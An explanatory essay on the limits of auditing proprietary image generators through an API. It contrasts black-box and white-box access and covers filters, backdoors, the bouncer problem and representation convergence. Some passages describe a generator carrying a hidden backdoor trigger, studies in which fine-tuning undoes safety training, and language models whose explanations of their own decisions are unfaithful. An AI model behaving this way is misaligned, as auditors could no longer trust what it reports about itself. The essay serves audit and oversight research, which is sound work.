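# What researchers cannot establish about proprietary image generators through an API

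## How image generators are built and what outsiders can see of them

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The generators in wide use since 2022 are neural networks, which compute pictures through long chains of arithmetic using billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the network on very large collections of pictures and captions. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can run the model, read its internal values as it makes a picture, and change them. Others, including OpenAI and Google, keep the weights on their own servers and offer pictures through apps and an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to the model. Researchers who study DALL-E 3 or ChatGPT Images this way send prompts and get pictures back. How much they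 can establish about the underlying model is in dispute. The dispute concerns how such models compute and what else the developer has put between the prompt and the picture.

### Diffusion models

Given the prompt "a red bicycle against a white wall", a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The standard example is Stable Diffusion, released with its weights in August 2022. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) is an interactive guide to its stages for people without technical training.

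The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Stable Diffusion's encoder comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, so its vectors already carry information about how things look.

The next stage works on a compressed code for a picture, the "latent" in "latent diffusion". For a 512 by 512 pixel picture, the first versions of Stable Diffusion use a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, 1/48 as many numbers as the pixels would need. The program fills this grid with noise. A network called the denoiser takes the grid and the prompt's vectors and predicts which part of the grid is noise, and the program subtracts some of the predicted noise. It repeats these two steps, typically a few dozen times.

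The words enter through an operation called cross-attention. For each grid position $i$ the denoiser computes a query vector $q_i$, and for each token $j$ a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, all by multiplication with learned weights. It then computes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and passes the sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ to position $i$. A large $a_{ij}$ means that position $i$ draws heavily on word $j$. Laid out over the grid, the values for "bicycle" often form a rough silhouette of the bicycle. Anyone who runs the model can print these maps; they never leave the server of a closed one.

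Another setting, the guidance scale $s$, controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. At each step the denoiser predicts the noise once with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and once without it, $\epsilon_u$, and the program uses $\epsilon_u + s(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$. When $s = 0$, the prompt has no effect. After the last step, a decoder expands the grid into pixels.

Whoever runs the model can also reuse the same starting noise and change only the wording of the prompt. In one comparison by Lee and colleagues, adding a phrase containing "pixar" to a prompt for a bunny made the animal more cartoonish and vivid but did not change its pose.

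### Autoregressive generators and the hybrid

An autoregressive generator works as a language model does: it predicts the next item of a sequence from all the items before it. To fit pictures into such a sequence, the developer trains a second network to represent a picture as a grid of entries from a fixed codebook. Each entry is an image token. Janus-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in 2025, represents a picture of 384 by 384 pixels as 576 tokens from a codebook of 16,384. Given a prompt $c$, the model picks the tokens $x_1$ to $x_N$ one at a time, according to

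$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. The tokens for the bicycle's front wheel, once chosen, become part of the input for the rest of the frame. Prompt and picture sit in one sequence and pass through the same layers, so the plain form of this design has no separate text encoder and no cross-attention between a picture and a text held apart from it. A method that reads cross-attention maps has nothing to read there, at least until someone adapts it.

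The two families can also be combined. *BLIP3-o* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid in which an autoregressive model produces continuous vectors and a diffusion model makes the picture from them. In their version, the autoregressive model reads the prompt together with some extra learned vectors, and its outputs at the positions of those extra vectors summarize the intended picture. A diffusion network conditioned on this summary turns noise into 64 vectors of the kind CLIP uses to describe pictures. A second diffusion model, the diffusion decoder, turns the 64 vectors into pixels. Chen and colleagues chose the hybrid partly because of hypotheses that GPT-4o image generation works in a similar way. Researchers have had to assess those hypotheses from the pictures GPT-4o produces.

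They also found a case where the training objective visibly affected the output. When they trained the model to minimise the squared distance between its vectors and the correct ones, it learned to predict the average of the pictures that would fit a prompt, so repeated runs gave almost identical results. Flow matching, a method related to diffusion in which the network learns to turn random noise into one particular sample, restored the variety. Inferring the training objective from the output is much less reliable. If a closed generator keeps returning much the same bicycle, the cause could be the training objective or a language model that rewrites every request into the same stock description.

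### The systems in question

OpenAI announced two diffusion models, DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and DALL-E 3 in September 2023. On 25 March 2025 it introduced image generation in GPT-4o, its general chat model at the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes this image generator as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. Developers got the same technology in April 2025 as gpt-image-1, and gpt-image-1.5 followed in December, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out in April 2026. Version 2.5 followed in September, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* presented its two models for developers, Flare and Sunburst.

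Images 2.6 dates from 4 November 2026. According to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* calls Flare "the smaller model" and Sunburst "the base model". Customers learn little more about how the two are related.

Google's rival line is called Nano Banana, and Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes it as "built on Gemini", the company's general model. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Google began moving its Pics app to Nano Banana 2.1 on 16 November. In *GPT Image 2.6 vs Seedream 5.5 vs Nano Banana*, the design-software company Linearity compared the image models available in its product on 4 December: Flare and Sunburst 2.6, Nano Banana Pro and 2.1, and ByteDance's Seedream 5.5.

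Much of the published work on the internals of open-weight diffusion models uses Stable Diffusion, its larger successor SDXL, or FLUX.1, which the German company Black Forest Labs released in 2024. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a model with 5.6 billion parameters (weights) on 15 October, in one version for further training and another that needs fewer steps per picture. *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reported that Qwen Image 2.1, whose image component has 7 billion parameters, runs on an older consumer graphics card. Earlier models in both lines are diffusion models. Qwen Image 2.1 scored 60.2 on Alibaba's own benchmark, against 67 for GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst. The gap is wider in early scores on the AI Arena ranking, at 1,228 against 1,423. Researchers can also study Janus-Pro, an autoregressive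 model, and BLIP3-o, a hybrid.

### What stands between the prompt and the picture

Every API request passes through a deployed system that includes more than the generator. OpenAI outlines most of the system's parts in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

The system usually rewrites the prompt or plans the image before the generator runs. According to a third-party tutorial, *Image generation*, the language model that calls the image generator as a tool in OpenAI's Responses API revises the prompt automatically. The thinking mode introduced with Images 2.0 can also search the web and reason about the request before generating an image. The generator may therefore receive a prompt quite different from the one the researcher typed. OpenAI's *Images* reference page lists a field that returns the revised prompt, but a fuller version of the entry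 in OpenAI's documentation limits that field to DALL-E 3.

The system then checks the prompt. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used classifiers, small models trained to sort requests into permitted and forbidden. For Images 2.5, it used language models to apply its policies. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines all text and pictures before they reach the image tool and can stop the process at that point.

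The generator runs next, but it may not produce all of the output. The API can return SVG files, which describe a picture as lines and shapes, and OpenAI's documentation mentions a setting that selects the model "used to author SVG output". A study of those files would be at least partly a study of that other model.

The safety reasoning model then inspects the finished picture and blocks it if it breaks the rules. Pictures that pass get C2PA metadata, an industry format for recording origin, and an invisible watermark. OpenAI has used Google DeepMind's SynthID for the watermark since version 2.5. The watermark has to alter the pixels slightly, which hardly matters when researchers count objects such as bicycles but does matter when they look for traces of the decoder in fine pixel statistics.

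These layers make many results ambiguous. Suppose a researcher asks for a harbour in the style of a named painter and gets a bland harbour. The rewriting step may have dropped the name, the generator may never have learned the style, or OpenAI may have trained the generator not to produce it. A harmless picture also does not show that the generator is unable to make a harmful one, because OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn forbidden requests into safe ones.

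Refusals can be more informative. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *API Issue*, reproduces the error returned by a request for six pictures from gpt-image-2. The error listed the stage of the block as "output" and the category as "sexual". If the stage label is accurate, the generator made something and a check on the finished pictures blocked it, which suggests that the generator can produce sexual content. However, the developer never saw the pictures and cannot tell whether the check was right. The developer also complains that ChatGPT accepts requests that the API rejects. This is one customer's account, but it is a reason to test both before assuming that the app's refusal rates apply to the API.

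### Levels of access

| Access | What the researcher has | What the researcher can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Prompts and pictures, with a language model in between | What ordinary users receive |
| API | A named model version, some settings, automated requests, error messages | How often an output or a refusal occurs over thousands of prompts, and how wording and settings change it |
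| Structured access | Supervised use of internals or records on the developer's terms | Whatever the agreement covers, for instance activations on chosen prompts, or pictures with the safety checks off |
| Weights | The model itself, without the developer's other layers | Activations and gradients, and the effect on the picture of changing them |
| Weights and training records | The model, its data and its training code | Also whether a picture was in the training data, and how different data would have changed the model |

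The first two rows are black-box access, where the researcher controls inputs and sees outputs. Holding the weights gives white-box access, which lets the researcher see activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers a layer produces while it processes one input, and gradients measure how much the output would shift if a given number changed slightly. With both, a researcher can carry out a causal intervention by changing an internal value and seeing what happens to the bicycle.

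The API exposes more than the chat window does, but it doesn't give researchers access to the weights. It can stream one to three partial pictures before the final one, and the developer decides what those previews show. Some AI companies let customers train a hosted model further on their own data, which would show how easily a missing style comes back. The software directory TrustList reports in *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026) that OpenAI's page for the model marks such training as unsupported.

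Any of these levels can also come with documentation access, which means access to training data, code, design records and internal test results. Developers publish a little of this material. OpenAI writes that it trained the 2.5 models on public internet data, material from partners, and data that users, trainers and researchers supplied or generated, and that it filtered out some harmful and personal content. An illustrator cannot tell from this description whether her drawings were used. She could not tell from published weights either, unless the developer also released the records, as Chen and colleagues did with BLIP3-o's training data and code.

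### Behavioural claims and internal claims

A behavioural claim is about what a system outputs under stated conditions, while an internal claim is about how the model computes or what it stores. They are easy to confuse because people describe a system's behaviour in terms that refer to its internals.

The complexity setting in Images 2.6 is an example. According to Mediasat, a media news site, it controls how much the model plans a scene before generating it. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide shows the results of one football prompt at low, medium and high complexity, and invites readers to compare the trophy, the uniforms and a sign. Anyone with an API key can test the behavioural claim that the pictures differ with the setting. The claim that the model plans is about its internals. It may well be true, and OpenAI is in a position to know, but richer pictures could also come from a longer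 rewritten prompt.

Researchers might also find that a system did not imitate a particular painter in 5,000 attempts. This finding describes the system's behaviour. It does not establish that the model can no longer imitate the painter, because a filter on the painter's name would produce the same results even if the model's weights still made imitation possible.

Even a model's behaviour is harder to establish than it seems. Linearity prompted each of the five models it tested once for a festival poster with two lines of text, and three returned images with no text. One of the three was Sunburst, which had produced poster text for Linearity on other prompts, and Linearity warned readers not to conclude that the model can't do it.

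The third pair contrasts "no prompt we tried returned a copy of this photograph" with "the model has not memorised this photograph". If an open model run offline reproduces a photograph in detail from a few words, its weights must contain the photograph in some form. A researcher who gets such a copy from ChatGPT Images in thinking mode can't draw that conclusion without first ruling out that the system found the photograph on the web a few seconds earlier.

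## The case that internal claims need internal access

Some researchers think that prompting cannot settle an internal claim, and that anyone who makes one has to examine the model itself. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) gave a detailed version of this view in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which concerns structured checks of whether an AI system meets a set of requirements. They pointed out that outside auditors of the leading systems had, as far as the public knew, mostly sent inputs and studied outputs. They worried that this would become the accepted standard, partly because companies were lobbying for it. Most of their examples concern language models and image classifiers, but the argument covers any system that a company keeps on its own servers.

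### What auditors miss from outside

Nobody can try every input, so auditors try the ones they expect to matter. According to Casper and colleagues, auditors therefore tend to miss faults that only unusual inputs set off. One example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger someone has planted in the model, often through its training data. A generator with a backdoor could draw normal bicycles for every prompt in a test set but draw a company's logo whenever a prompt contained one odd string of letters.

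Auditors also can't test the parts of a system separately. Casper and colleagues mention input and output filters in particular. These filters are one reason why so many things can cause a generator to return a bland harbour instead of one in the style of the painter named in the prompt.

Test results can also mislead, because they depend on which prompts the auditor chose, and a developer who knows the test can correct the outputs on those prompts without fixing the fault. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) proves a related limit for ordinary performance scores. If the test items may have been in the training data, an evaluator who sees only the outputs on those items can measure performance accurately only when nearly all relevant inputs come from a small set.

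Casper and colleagues add that explanations produced without internal access are often wrong about which part of the input caused the output. Without that access, auditors who find a bad output can give the developer little more than that example to train against, and training against it may not fix the cause.

Access to the weights makes other tests possible. Gradients show which small changes to an input would push the output towards a failure, so auditors can search for bad inputs systematically. Auditors can also alter activations directly, which helps them find failures that are hard to trigger with a prompt. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can bring back abilities that the developer tried to train away. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of language models.

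For claims about what a model lacks, Casper and colleagues' most important point is that a finite number of queries can't rule out a failure without further assumptions. Prompts can show that a failure exists only by producing it. They give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' political views. If an auditor trains a classifier on the chatbot's activations, and the classifier cannot tell whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the chatbot seems to have no such information to act on. They consider this stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander than a set of even-handed replies.

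A researcher could run the same test on an image generator. If no classifier can detect from the activations whether a prompt named a certain painter, the name is very unlikely to be affecting the picture. But the classifier may fail only because it is poor, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

Access to documentation lets auditors answer different questions. Researchers who searched public training sets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked, and they could hardly have established its presence from a model's outputs. Records of the developer's tests help auditors decide what to test next. To check a developer's claim to have fixed something, auditors can compare the weights from before and after.

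Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had. The finding "We found no imitation of living painters" is weak if the team sent prompts through all the filters, and much stronger if it switched the filters off and tried to train the imitation back in. Casper and colleagues say a rigorous audit needs white-box access and access to thorough documentation, but that these are not sufficient because auditors with full access may still have bad incentives. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recommend black-box access as the minimum for any audit because its evidence definitely comes from the system under test, but even they accept that it is not always enough.

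### Two systems with the same pictures

Two systems can differ internally and still return the same distribution of images for every prompt a researcher tries. The researcher then cannot determine from those prompts which system is answering, no matter how many times they run them.

Suppose that Orla Venn, an invented painter, is known for her harbours. In the untaught system, a company has left her paintings out of the training data. The generator cannot imitate her, and her name in a prompt has no effect on the picture. In the filtered system, another company has trained its generator on 400 of her paintings, and the generator can imitate her well. But a filter recognises every request that would lead to a Venn-like picture, deletes the part about Venn and passes on the rest. The two systems respond identically to all other requests. A researcher who asks either one for a harbour at dusk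 by Orla Venn gets an ordinary harbour at dusk.

Let $D$ be all the pictures the researcher has collected, $F$ the hypothesis that they come from the filtered system, and $U$ the hypothesis that they come from the untaught one. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the pictures:

$$\frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(U \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(D \mid U)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(U)}$$

Both systems produce any given collection of pictures with the same probability, so the first fraction on the right is 1. A researcher who started at even odds will still be at even odds no matter how many prompts they run.

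The question is easy to answer with internal access. A researcher who has the filtered system's generator can run it without the filter and get a Venn harbour. The training records would list the 400 paintings. If the company had trained the suppression into the weights instead of using a separate filter, the researcher would need to do more work, such as examining activations or fine-tuning the model on a few harbours to see how quickly her style came back.

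The difference matters even when the systems produce matching pictures. Venn may want to know whether the company used her work. Also, if the filtered system's weights leaked, anyone could use them to imitate her.

A perfect filter is an idealisation, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two real networks that draw effectively the same picture, a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. Kumar and colleagues trained the second, which has the same layout of neurons, from random weights to reproduce the skull.

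In the original network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. Changing a single weight could adjust the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained copy had no such symmetry until its output layer, and changes to its weights only distorted the picture. The claim "this network uses one mechanism for both halves of the face" is therefore true of the original and false of the copy, but someone could not have told the two apart by checking every pixel. The result shows that networks can draw the same picture and still work differently inside, even when nobody designed them to deceive an observer. It does not indicate how often large generators differ in this way, because these networks are tiny and each draws a single picture.

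### Explanations from the owner

Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) argue that researchers cannot rely on a company's remote explanations to learn what happens inside its system. They compare the company to a bouncer who turns a man away from a club because of his skin colour but blames his white shoes. The man can confirm that his shoes are white and that he was turned away, but not that white shoes would keep anyone else out.

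The proof considers a service that makes yes-or-no decisions. Its input $x$ has a legitimate part, such as shoes, and a part that the service must not use, such as skin colour. The service first makes its real decision, $y = C(x)$, using both parts. It then builds a substitute rule $C'$ that ignores the forbidden part but gives the same answer for this input, $C'(x) = y$. It returns the real decision with an accurate explanation of the substitute rule.

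Such a rule is easy to find because it has to agree with the real one in only one case. Of all the possible yes-or-no rules based on the legitimate part alone, exactly half give the required answer for this visitor. The explanation fits both the visitor and the decision, so checking that one explanation cannot expose the trick. Le Merrer and Trédan deliberately made their conditions strict for the provider, and a service that gives vague or partial reasons can mislead people more easily.

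Comparing several explanations can expose a service that hides its use of a forbidden attribute. If two applicants are alike in every legitimate respect and only one is accepted, the forbidden attribute must have made the difference. A service that uses the attribute always has at least one such "incoherent pair", but an investigator has to find it. The preprint version of *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) tested small neural networks trained on 1,000 German credit records by swapping four sensitive attributes between applicants. The decision changed in 4.25% of tests, and the paper estimates that a user would need about 160 pairs to be 99% confident of detecting the dependence. That is impractical for a single loan applicant, but a researcher with an API key could send 160 pairs of prompts in an afternoon.

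The method only partly transfers to image systems. A refusal is a yes-or-no decision, so a researcher can test the reason given for it. Suppose the stated reason for refusing a battle scene is violence, but the system accepts the same scene with a different painter's name. Then violence was not the whole reason. Random variation complicates even this test, because a check on finished pictures may block one picture and pass another from the same prompt.

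The test does not work on the pictures themselves. Le Merrer and Trédan note that it requires mutually exclusive outputs. Two different harbours drawn from one prompt do not contradict each other, so a false account of how a model planned a harbour would produce no incoherent pair.

This holds even if the company is honest. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions. So a chatbot's explanation of why its image tool produced a particular image is weak evidence about the image model.

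### What is particular to pictures

The bouncer problem and the argument from identical outputs apply to text as much as to images, but evidence is harder to collect from images. Some language-model APIs return the probability of each token along with the text. Casper and colleagues and Cen and Alur classify such probabilities as grey-box access, meaning limited information about a system's inner workings. The probabilities can reveal that a language model has a one-in-a-million chance of completing a sentence with a certain name, even if the name never appears in the text.

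An autoregressive image generator computes a probability for each image token, but an API that returns only finished pictures reveals neither the probabilities nor the tokens. A diffusion model has no token probabilities. With either kind of model, researchers have to estimate how often something occurs by generating many pictures and counting how many show it.

Counting requires a judge, human or automatic, to decide whether each harbour looks like a Venn. A judge that wrongly says yes to one ordinary harbour in 200 will raise about 50 false alarms in 10,000 pictures, and a single real Venn could easily be missed among them.

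Lee and colleagues could isolate the effect of one phrase on their picture of a bunny because they controlled the starting noise. Without that control, a researcher has to average over many pictures to separate the phrase's effect from random variation.

More informative outputs would make these measurements easier but would not answer the logical argument, because even exact probabilities for every picture would be the same for the untaught system and the perfectly filtered one.

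### How much the argument proves

The argument shows only that pictures do not entail an internal claim; they can still be evidence for one. The Venn example works only if the filter is perfect. Suppose it misses one request in 1,000, and each miss produces a recognisable Venn harbour. A researcher who starts at even odds and sees no Venn in 5,000 attempts should then put the odds that the system is filtered at about 1 to 150. If the filter misses only one request in 10,000, the same result lowers the odds only to about 3 to 5.

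*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a general rule for randomly drawn prompts. If a behaviour occurs with frequency $\varepsilon$, catching it with probability $1-\eta$ takes about $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ queries. A 95% chance of catching the one-in-10,000 leak therefore takes about 30,000 queries. Researchers who choose their prompts well may need far fewer. If the filter fails mostly on misspelt names, a researcher who tries misspelling Venn will find out quickly, and one clear imitation is strong evidence that the system is not the untaught one.

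Outputs can also help classify systems by properties that no single output reveals. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) represented models by their responses to a set of queries and used these representations to infer hidden properties. Under their assumptions, a bound on the probability of doing no better than chance shrinks exponentially as the number of queries grows. But this kind of classification normally needs reference models with known properties. Outsiders studying closed image generators would mostly have to use open models as references, and these may differ from the closed ones in relevant ways.

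In 1956 Edward Moore studied what experiments on inputs and outputs can reveal about the internal state of a simple machine. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Automata, experiments with* states that no algorithm can work out every machine of a certain type from such experiments if the number of internal states is unknown, though a large part of these machines can be worked out. Defenders of output testing can make a similar case for image generators if they can justify assumptions that rule out other internal mechanisms consistent with the same outputs.

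Researchers with internal access also need judgement. A researcher with the untaught system's weights would find no filter to switch off. To test whether the model is unable to imitate Venn, the researcher would have to look for a prompt or a change to the activations that brought out her style, and failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

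## The case that outputs and open models are enough

The opposing view combines two independent claims. The first is that researchers should study an image generator's pictures, because people encounter the generator only through them. The second is that an open model can stand in for a closed one, because networks trained on similar data come to represent that data in similar ways.

### Judging a generator by its pictures

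If 95 of every 100 pictures of a nurse show a woman, viewers get the same impression whatever happens in the model's layers. A painter can lose a commission to a convincing imitation however the model produced it. Someone concerned with these effects could at most use an account of the layers to predict the pictures, which are already available.

Cen and Alur support output testing by comparing it with other kinds of audit access. An auditor might see the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, or the finished model. None of the first three is enough to establish how the finished model behaves, because the same data or procedure can yield models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Queries to the finished model provide evidence about that particular model. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights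 to crash-testing it and inspecting every part.

Supporters of black-box tests argue that the tests have two further advantages. Auditors choose the inputs, so they can test a generator before its release or on requests that no user has yet made. The tests also don't depend on the model's design. A researcher could send the same 5,000 prompts to both DALL-E 3, which is a diffusion model, and GPT-4o image generation, whereas a tool that reads cross-attention maps might need rebuilding for each new design.

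Cen and Alur also claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This claim is too strong for image generators, because a customer found that ChatGPT accepted requests the API refused. Their list of future work includes making sure that audit evidence reflects the deployed system.

They treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor writes the requirement as a function $g$ of the system $f$, so that the system complies when $g(f) \le 0$. Two of their examples show where output testing is strong and where it is weak. One limits the difference between two groups' rates:

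$$g(f) = \left|\,\text{rate}_1 - \text{rate}_2\,\right| - \eta$$

The other limits the worst result over a set $S$ of inputs:

$$g(f) = \max_{x \in S} \ell(f(x), x) - \eta$$

Here $\eta$ is the tolerance and $\ell$ measures how bad an output is. Random prompts estimate a rate well, so a researcher can measure how often the prompt "a chief executive" produces a picture of a woman. Cen and Alur suggest copyright infringement as a case of the second kind. There, $\ell$ has to rise as a picture gets closer to the protected work. A sample of prompts gives only a lower bound on the maximum, because an untested prompt may produce a closer copy.

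The auditor must also decide whether to presume that the system complies. Under that presumption, the company gains by disclosing little, because thin evidence won't overturn it. If the auditor instead presumes that the system does not comply, the company has a reason to supply evidence. A presumption of noncompliance could therefore get a regulator more information from a company without the regulator prescribing which internals the company must open.

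Cen and Alur write that black-box audits cannot reveal whether a developer followed good practice or what the developer intended, and intentions matter for assigning blame under much of US law. They suggest filling such gaps with token probabilities or related open models, and they note that auditing "unlearning", the removal of something a model has learned, may require more knowledge of the model. They doubt only that auditors usually need access to the whole training pipeline.

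Evidence could refute the factual claim that output tests are enough to protect people from bad outputs, but not the value judgement that effects on people are what matters. Suppose a generator passed a large, well-designed output test and then harmed its users in a way that an inspection of its weights had predicted. One such case would show that output tests can fall short, and repeated cases would refute the claim. Some harms also don't come from the pictures. Orla Venn, the invented painter, may object to a company's use of her work even if no user ever sees an imitation, and a defender of output testing has to concede that testing the pictures won't settle her complaint.

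### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that researchers can learn about one network by studying another. It proposes that networks with different designs, training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. On this view, pictures and captions are different traces of the same world, and better networks recover more of it from either.

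A representation, in their sense, is the vector that a network assigns to an input. Vectors from two networks can't be compared number by number, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. For each of $n$ inputs, let $S_A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs that network $A$ puts nearest to input $i$, and $S_B(i)$ the same for network $B$. The score is the average overlap:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_A(i) \cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

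If the two networks agree on four of the ten nearest neighbours of a harbour photograph, that photograph scores 0.4.

They applied this measure, with $k = 10$, to 78 vision models and 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 standard tasks agreed more with one another than weak models did. All 78 models turn pictures into vectors and none was a text-to-image generator, while 49 of them shared one small architecture and one training method.

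They then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, and compared the neighbourhoods. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, where chance would give about 0.01 and identical neighbourhoods 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences unexplained.

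They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations are good for many tasks at once, larger networks are better able to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also proved a result for an idealised world. Contrastive learning trains a network to tell pairs of observations that occur together from random pairs. Under their assumptions, the network's representation $f$ ends up satisfying

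$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities would be the same for pictures as for captions, and both networks would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof strictly holds only for one-to-one correspondence. Diffusion models and autoregressive generators also learn from different objectives, so for them the proof is at best suggestive.

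### Disputes over the measurements

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the size of a network can inflate similarity scores. With some measures, unrelated representations score higher as their vectors have more dimensions relative to the number of samples. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The more layers they compare, the more likely they are to find a high score by chance.

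To correct for both, they shuffled the captions among the pictures, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only the similarity above what shuffled data would normally produce. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures, as Huh and colleagues had done. With this correction, the correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that uses all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They say this "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis.

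Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, think that even this surviving agreement is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a harbour may be any pictures with water in them, so two networks can agree because there are no closer matches. Among millions, a vision model can find harbours seen from the same angle while a language model finds captions about the same port. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It held steady only when they set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so in their view Gröger and colleagues had measured agreement on broad categories too.

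Huh and colleagues had found that longer captions increased agreement, as they should if short captions were the obstacle. Koepke and colleagues found the same, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision models.

Researchers still disagree about convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) reports that the choice of test items can raise or lower the measured alignment. This is another reason not to treat an alignment score as a fixed property of two models.

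The collapse in agreement between text and vision models matters less for image generators than it may seem, because the stand-in claim depends on agreement between two models that both learned from pictures. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs trained on the same kind of data, such as two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. Among these measurements, this is the best evidence for the stand-in claim, although it comes from models that analyze pictures rather than generate them.

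Shared neighbourhoods don't establish shared mechanisms. Two generators might both place harbours near quays in their representations but use different layers to draw them, much as the two skull networks that Kumar and colleagues compared drew the same picture in different ways. Researchers also can't infer from convergence what a particular company did. The hypothesis predicts similar representations from similar data, and the question about Orla Venn is whether the company's data differed from everyone else's.

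### Carrying a finding from one model to another

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, made a narrower and more testable proposal. If two models share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and learned from the same data, then a single linear map plus a constant should turn one model's activations into the other's:

$$h_T(x) \approx A\,h_S(x) + p$$

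Here $h_S(x)$ and $h_T(x)$ are the activations of the source and target models at chosen layers for an input $x$. Researchers fit the matrix $A$ and the vector $p$ by running both models on the same text. Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens for base models.

Bello and colleagues tested whether steering vectors found in one language model work in a larger one. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that changes its behaviour when researchers add it. Researchers can find one by averaging the activations on prompts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that don't. Bello and colleagues found vectors in Google's open model Gemma-2-2b, which has about 2 billion parameters, then mapped them into Gemma-2-9b, which has about 9 billion, and added them there. A vector for dogs made the large model continue an unrelated passage with a dog-catcher and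 fleas. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, the mapped vectors shifted the large model's preferences much as vectors found in the large model itself did. Because adding the vectors changed the model's behaviour, these results are causal evidence, which is stronger than a similarity score.

Bello and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They compared the features found in each model by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a small number of active features. They fitted one model's matrix of 16,384 feature vectors to the other's, and treated an error of about 114 as small because random matrices gave much larger errors. But if each feature vector has length one, a common convention, the whole matrix has a size of only 128, and an unrelated random matrix on the same scale would give an error of about 113. The fit would then show no relationship between the two sets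 of features.

The steering result supports transfer under favourable conditions, between models that share a developer, family and tokenizer. Bello and colleagues leave open whether transfer works between families, and they mention concurrent work that found mixed or negative results for maps of this type. In published work on images, *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) also tested a closely related pair. It used a small nonlinear network to map a steering direction from a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 back to the base model.

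In practice, researchers also need activations from both models to fit the map or check it, so they can't do either with Janus-Pro and an API key for ChatGPT Images. The hypothesis gives them a reason to expect that a finding about an open model carries over to a closed one, but no way to transfer the finding.

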